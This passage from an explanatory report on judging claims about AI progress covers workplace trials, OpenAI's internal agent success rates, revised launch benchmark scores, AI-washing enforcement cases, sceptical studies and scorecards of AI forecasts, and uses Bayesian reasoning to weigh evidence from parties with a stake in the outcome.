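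Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is useful evidence because Epoch AI also publishes the ECI and had no obvious reason to discredit it. However, the evidence comes from one small research group, and a model can save its users a lot of time even if its work falls short of what they would accept from a colleague.

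### OpenAI's figures for its own research

The largest set of results from ordinary use comes from OpenAI, which makes the models. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect research inside the company and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates how often the agents completed tasks without human help.

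| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI is measuring its own performance. It estimates the human times, decides what counts as success and keeps the tasks private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they gave the agents more ambitious work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

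Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to criticize forecasts based on time horizons. Naam converts ECI ratings into METR-style horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratio is 33.

Ratios at the 80% level exaggerate the gap, because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, perhaps because a necessary file was missing, a model would have to solve 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. For the model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the 80% horizon would fall to 11 minutes, but the 50% horizon would fall only to 7 hours. Naam's objections include impossible tasks.

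Impossible tasks can't explain everything, though. If OpenAI's October agents had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and β was still 0.46, they should have solved about 85% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours was 46%. Impossible tasks would explain that difference only if they made up nearly half of the total. It seems more likely that OpenAI's ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length, because it depends on unstated context and isn't graded automatically. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised work, even if the multiples are too large.

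### Why economic figures lag and blur ability

If models' abilities carry over to actual work, productivity gains might show up in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He also estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the effects of the stock market boom.

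The first two figures measure spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP however well the models inside it work, though most of the money goes on imports, which GDP excludes. Only productivity, the amount that people produce per hour, could reflect what the models do, and even a very capable model may barely change it at first. If AI halves the time needed for a tenth of all work, but only a fifth of firms use it, the economy saves 1% of its working hours. Statisticians would struggle to separate that saving from the effects of other changes that year.

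Firms may also have to reorganise before they benefit. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) said that factories before electrification were laid out around a large central engine, with belts driving the machines. Electricity made a better layout possible, but manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get it. The comparison explains how a useful technology can have little effect at first, but it doesn't show that AI is useful, because a useless technology would have little effect too.

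Economists are still trying to establish who uses AI at all. A Brookings podcast (2026) presents surveys of firms and workers in the United States and Europe on this question.

### Brittle models, unrepresentative tests or slow adoption?

When a model scores well but seems to achieve little, there are at least three possible reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
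|---|---|
| The model is brittle | It passes a task in the benchmark's setting and fails an equally hard one in another setting |
| The test is unrepresentative | It copes with changed settings, but fails once the task includes parts of the job that the test leaves out |
| Adoption is slow | It does the whole job well in a blind trial, but few firms use it or have reorganised around it |

A company could use its own work to find out why a model that scores well on a benchmark brings it no benefit. It would take a benchmark task that the model passes, such as fixing a described bug, and set up the same kind of bug in its own code with equally full instructions. Several programmers would attempt both versions to confirm that they take about as long. If the model fails only the company's version, it is brittle. If it passes both, the company would next give it the customer's vague complaint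 instead of a description of the bug. If it fails then, the benchmark left out the hard part, which was working out what was wrong. If it passes that as well and the company still gets no benefit, the likely obstacle is how the company works.

Slow adoption can't explain OpenAI's 46%, because its researchers had already given those tasks to agents. It could still explain much of what Furman found, since most firms have adopted AI far less than OpenAI has. The failures on METR's judgement tasks suggest that the older task set was unrepresentative, because it didn't measure the ability to design a useful evaluation, which is a different skill from passing one.

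It is harder to say how much brittleness contributes. An agent might fail to write OpenAI's serving code because the code base is unfamiliar, or because the task is harder than its estimated length suggests. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's figures don't pair each task with an equally hard one in a familiar setting, so they can't separate the two causes.

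## Weighing claims by companies, investors and critics

Few readers can rerun a benchmark or a workplace trial, so they also have to consider who is making a claim and what they gain if others believe it. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Its investors gain if the valuation rises, and firms that build products on its models gain too. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes praise from the maker of Devin, a coding agent that runs on the model.

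Benchmark owners get attention when companies quote their tests, and some, such as Arena, also get contracts. Academics need to publish, and a surprising failure is as publishable as a surprising success. Professional sceptics have past statements to defend and an audience that expects scepticism.

An incentive to announce an advance makes people more likely to announce one that isn't real. Their announcements are therefore weaker evidence, though the claims may still be true.

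### How much an announcement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an advance is real after a company has claimed it:

P(real | claim) = P(claim | real) × P(real) / [P(claim | real) × P(real) + P(claim | not real) × P(not real)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has made some advance. The company would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it weren't, perhaps because its staff had misread a test. After the announcement, the probability that the advance is real is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7), or 39%.

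Now suppose an outside group tries to replicate the result, with a 0.8 probability of success if the advance is real and 0.1 if it isn't. If the group succeeds, the probability that the advance is real rises from 39% to 84%. The replication adds 45 points, while the announcement added 9, because a successful replication is eight times as likely if the advance is real and the announcement is only one and a half times as likely. If the company were equally likely to make the claim whether or not the advance was real, the claim should not change the probability.

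These invented figures also show how a replication can be weak. If the outside group reuses a leaked test, its chance of a false success might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the probability that the claim is true would rise only to 51%. Ten news stories about one announcement shouldn't raise it at all, unless the reporters checked something.

A reader can learn more from a company's silence than from an announcement. In the same example, the probability drops from 30% to about 10% if the company says nothing. So it's worth noticing when a developer stops reporting a benchmark, although it may have a good reason, as OpenAI did when it dropped SWE-bench Verified.

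### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then claimed that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", which Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) also quotes. GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

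Sellke's wording was accurate. A problem can be "listed as open" because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution. Weil introduced the error by changing the phrase.

Real solutions followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is also one of Erdős's problems, and OpenAI released hundreds of other results that October. Comparing the two cases shows which checks could have told them apart.

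| Question | Ten problems, October 2025 | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Did mathematicians list the problem as open? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the model produce? | References to existing papers | A new argument |
| Had anyone already solved it? | Yes | No |

Reading GPT-5's output would have been enough, since a reference to a paper is not a new proof. A proof checker would not have helped, because it ignores where an idea came from. Originality is harder to judge when the model writes out a full proof without naming its source. Someone who knows the field then has to search the literature, and may still miss an obscure paper that the model trained on.

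Finding ten overlooked solutions was useful, and nobody would have objected if Weil had described it as a literature search. The episode is a reason to want more outside evidence for OpenAI's next mathematical claim, but not to assume the claim is false. That assumption would have been wrong for the unit distance conjecture, where outside mathematicians, including Gowers, confirmed that the solution was the model's own.

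### The scores that OpenAI revised after a launch

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra went up on 3 September 2026, disappeared, and returned later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics. Some of the numbers had changed again by the next day.

| Metric | Model | First version | Republished version | Next day |
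|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, a hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The other two changes were small. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark.

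Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20, then shrank to 15. All the FrontierMath percentages are consistent with a test of 41 questions. If so, Fable's ten-point drop amounts to four fewer correct answers.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Whether noise could have halved Astra's hallucination rate depends on how many questions the test had. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 4.2% rate is 2 points, so chance could easily explain a fall to 2%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document for the model doesn't give the number of questions.

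Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. In its post, OpenAI describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", which introduces the same upward bias as publishing the best of several variants. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious, saying that settings are typically still shifting in the days before a launch. Chen wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

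The evidence fits haste better than a plan to deceive. The change to ExploitBench made Astra's predecessor look better, which doesn't help Astra. OpenAI also restored the less flattering hallucination rate within about a day, though possibly because Fortune was asking questions. But OpenAI weakened its case by giving Fortune two technical explanations for the post's disappearance and then saying that it couldn't disclose the reason.

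Outside tests supported part of OpenAI's account. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra state-of-the-art in several fields, including software engineering. But Artificial Analysis gave it 67 on a coding index, behind Fable 5.1's 70, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. This was a relative fall of 45%, compared with about two thirds on OpenAI's own test. Both tests support the claim that Astra hallucinates less than the previous model. Neither establishes a general hallucination rate of 4% or 51%, because the rate depends so heavily on the questions.

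### Admissions against interest

The Next Web also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's adapter score on ARC-AGI-3 with the older model's score under the standard harness. People rarely invent admissions that make them look bad, so such admissions are usually better evidence than boasts.

International Business Times UK reported that in November 2026 Elon Musk called Grok 4.8, a model his company had not yet released, "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the head of a company would say this with probability 0.3 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false, the remark is 30 times as likely if it is true. Musk could still have been mistaken, or have wanted to lower expectations before a launch. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That is an ordinary promotional claim, and his admission about Grok 4.8 doesn't make it more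 believable.

The same reasoning applies to other people with a position to defend. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially raised Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini notes. LeCun's statement deserves more weight than the denial, though a former employee has less to lose than a current one. Likewise, Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof is stronger evidence than praise from Anthropic's staff.

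### False claims to customers and investors

Companies also make claims about AI to investors and consumers, and US regulators can punish them if those claims are false. Lawyers call false claims of this kind *AI washing*, after "greenwashing". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers.

In March 2024, the SEC (2024) settled the earliest cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a combined $400,000. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, covers two larger cases, Kubient and Nate. The latest cases include the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) and an order against Cox Media Group and two partners, which the FTC (2026) finalized in August.

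| Company | What it claimed | What the regulator found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have that ability |
| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Call-centre workers placed the orders, and the automation rate was "effectively zero" |
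| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text |
| Cox Media Group, 2026 | Its AI targeted advertising using conversations near people's devices | It resold email lists |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | It would earn up to $250 million by 2024 and had a waiting list | Its marketplace was never commercially viable, and there was no list |

Many of these are allegations. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and GenesisAI settled without admitting the allegations. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, and according to Quinn Emanuel, his is the first such case heading for trial. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The description of what Cox really sold comes from Quartz (2026).

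Of the cases in the table, Workado's is the most relevant to brittleness. The FTC alleges that the company promised accuracy on ordinary writing, such as blog posts, though the model behind its detector had been trained or adjusted only for academic text. A customer who tested the detector on student essays might have found nothing wrong. The other cases in the table are cruder, because the AI was missing, did little of the work, or had no market. In a separate case, the FTC accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed and making false promises about earnings and refunds.

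No regulator in these cases had to decide whether a frontier model can reason, so the absence of a penalty for an AI laboratory's benchmark claims is not evidence that they are accurate. Regulators may still take up the question. In October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

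### Are company filings more reliable than marketing?

Public companies have to file documents with the SEC and can be penalized for false statements in them, so a claim in a filing should be more informative than the same claim in a launch post. In the earlier example, the company had a 0.6 probability of announcing an advance that wasn't real. If the threat of prosecution reduced that to 0.2, the company's claim alone would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the advance is real from 30% to 66%, instead of to 39%.

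But the threat of penalties doesn't always prevent false claims. Delphia made false statements in SEC filings as well as on its website, and Kubient made them in the documents for its first sale of shares. The penalties can also be small. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, and its founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of the amount raised. In May 2026, two years after the first AI-washing cases, the SEC (2026) charged a Texas man, Nathan Fuller, with raising about $12.3 million through misrepresentations, including a promise to trade with AI bots.

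Filings are most useful for the details they make a company specify. SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would consider whether a company distinguishes the AI it uses from the AI it plans to use, and whether it has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reports that this guidance created no new obligations, and that in December 2025 an SEC advisory committee found companies' disclosures uneven and recommended that each company define what it means by AI. A reader can check whether a launch post describes current or planned AI by comparing it with the company's filing. If the post describes an agent that "does the work of an analyst" and the filing describes a plan to develop one, the filing is the better guide to what exists.

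### Weak evidence on the sceptical side

Negative findings can spread just as easily on thin evidence. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the MIT project NANDA, became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects.

The report's own figures don't support the popular version. It found that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool into regular use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The other 95% includes many organisations that never ran one. About 40% of organisations reported using general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report also recommended AI agents that learn from experience, which is close to what NANDA works on, so a bleak view of existing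 tools suited NANDA too. Pilots can also fail because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, so even an accurate failure rate would be weak evidence of what the models can do.

Sceptics' predictions need the same scrutiny as companies' promises. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the next month.

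A critic with a stake can still have a good point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents results from the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts people made in July 2024, largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their predictions. The institute had already warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human data ages.

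A live contest avoids the problem of old data. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. So Good Judgment was right to question the comparison, but its objection doesn't show that people are still far ahead. However, a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, and people earned the four highest individual scores.

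### Who has been right about the pace of progress?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospect of human-level AI, scored forecasts of AI progress covering about 18 months. Most were too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone would have done well by expecting whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

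| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a major open mathematical problem (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours in April |
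| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

Forecasters were wrong by decades about mathematics but by only a few months about revenue. Most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd judges that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described.

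The article makes Todd's leaning clear. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused the piece of repeating company hype. A finding that almost everyone was too cautious helps to vindicate that piece. But Todd also reports personal misses in detail, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Todd's formal forecasts answered a panel's questions, so Todd could not have chosen the questions afterwards to suit the conclusion.

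The timing of the exercise is a bigger problem than the leaning. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may still turn out to be too high. The timing therefore biases the count toward forecasts that were too low, though it can't explain a score of 94% where Todd had expected 32%. The six misses are also closer to one large mistake than to separate ones, because they all came after progress sped up in 2024 and many forecasters expected it to slow again.

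Another scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to show the opposite. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

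A success rate of 20% across five cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The ledger is also limited to "the loudest public predictions", and its count excludes seven others that are still open. Bold predictions with early deadlines are the first that can be marked as failed, so an early count will contain many of them. A prediction that misses by six months also counts the same as one that misses by twenty years. Both scorecards could be correct even if Musk and Altman were too early by only a year or two and the researchers who said 2054 were too late by almost three decades.
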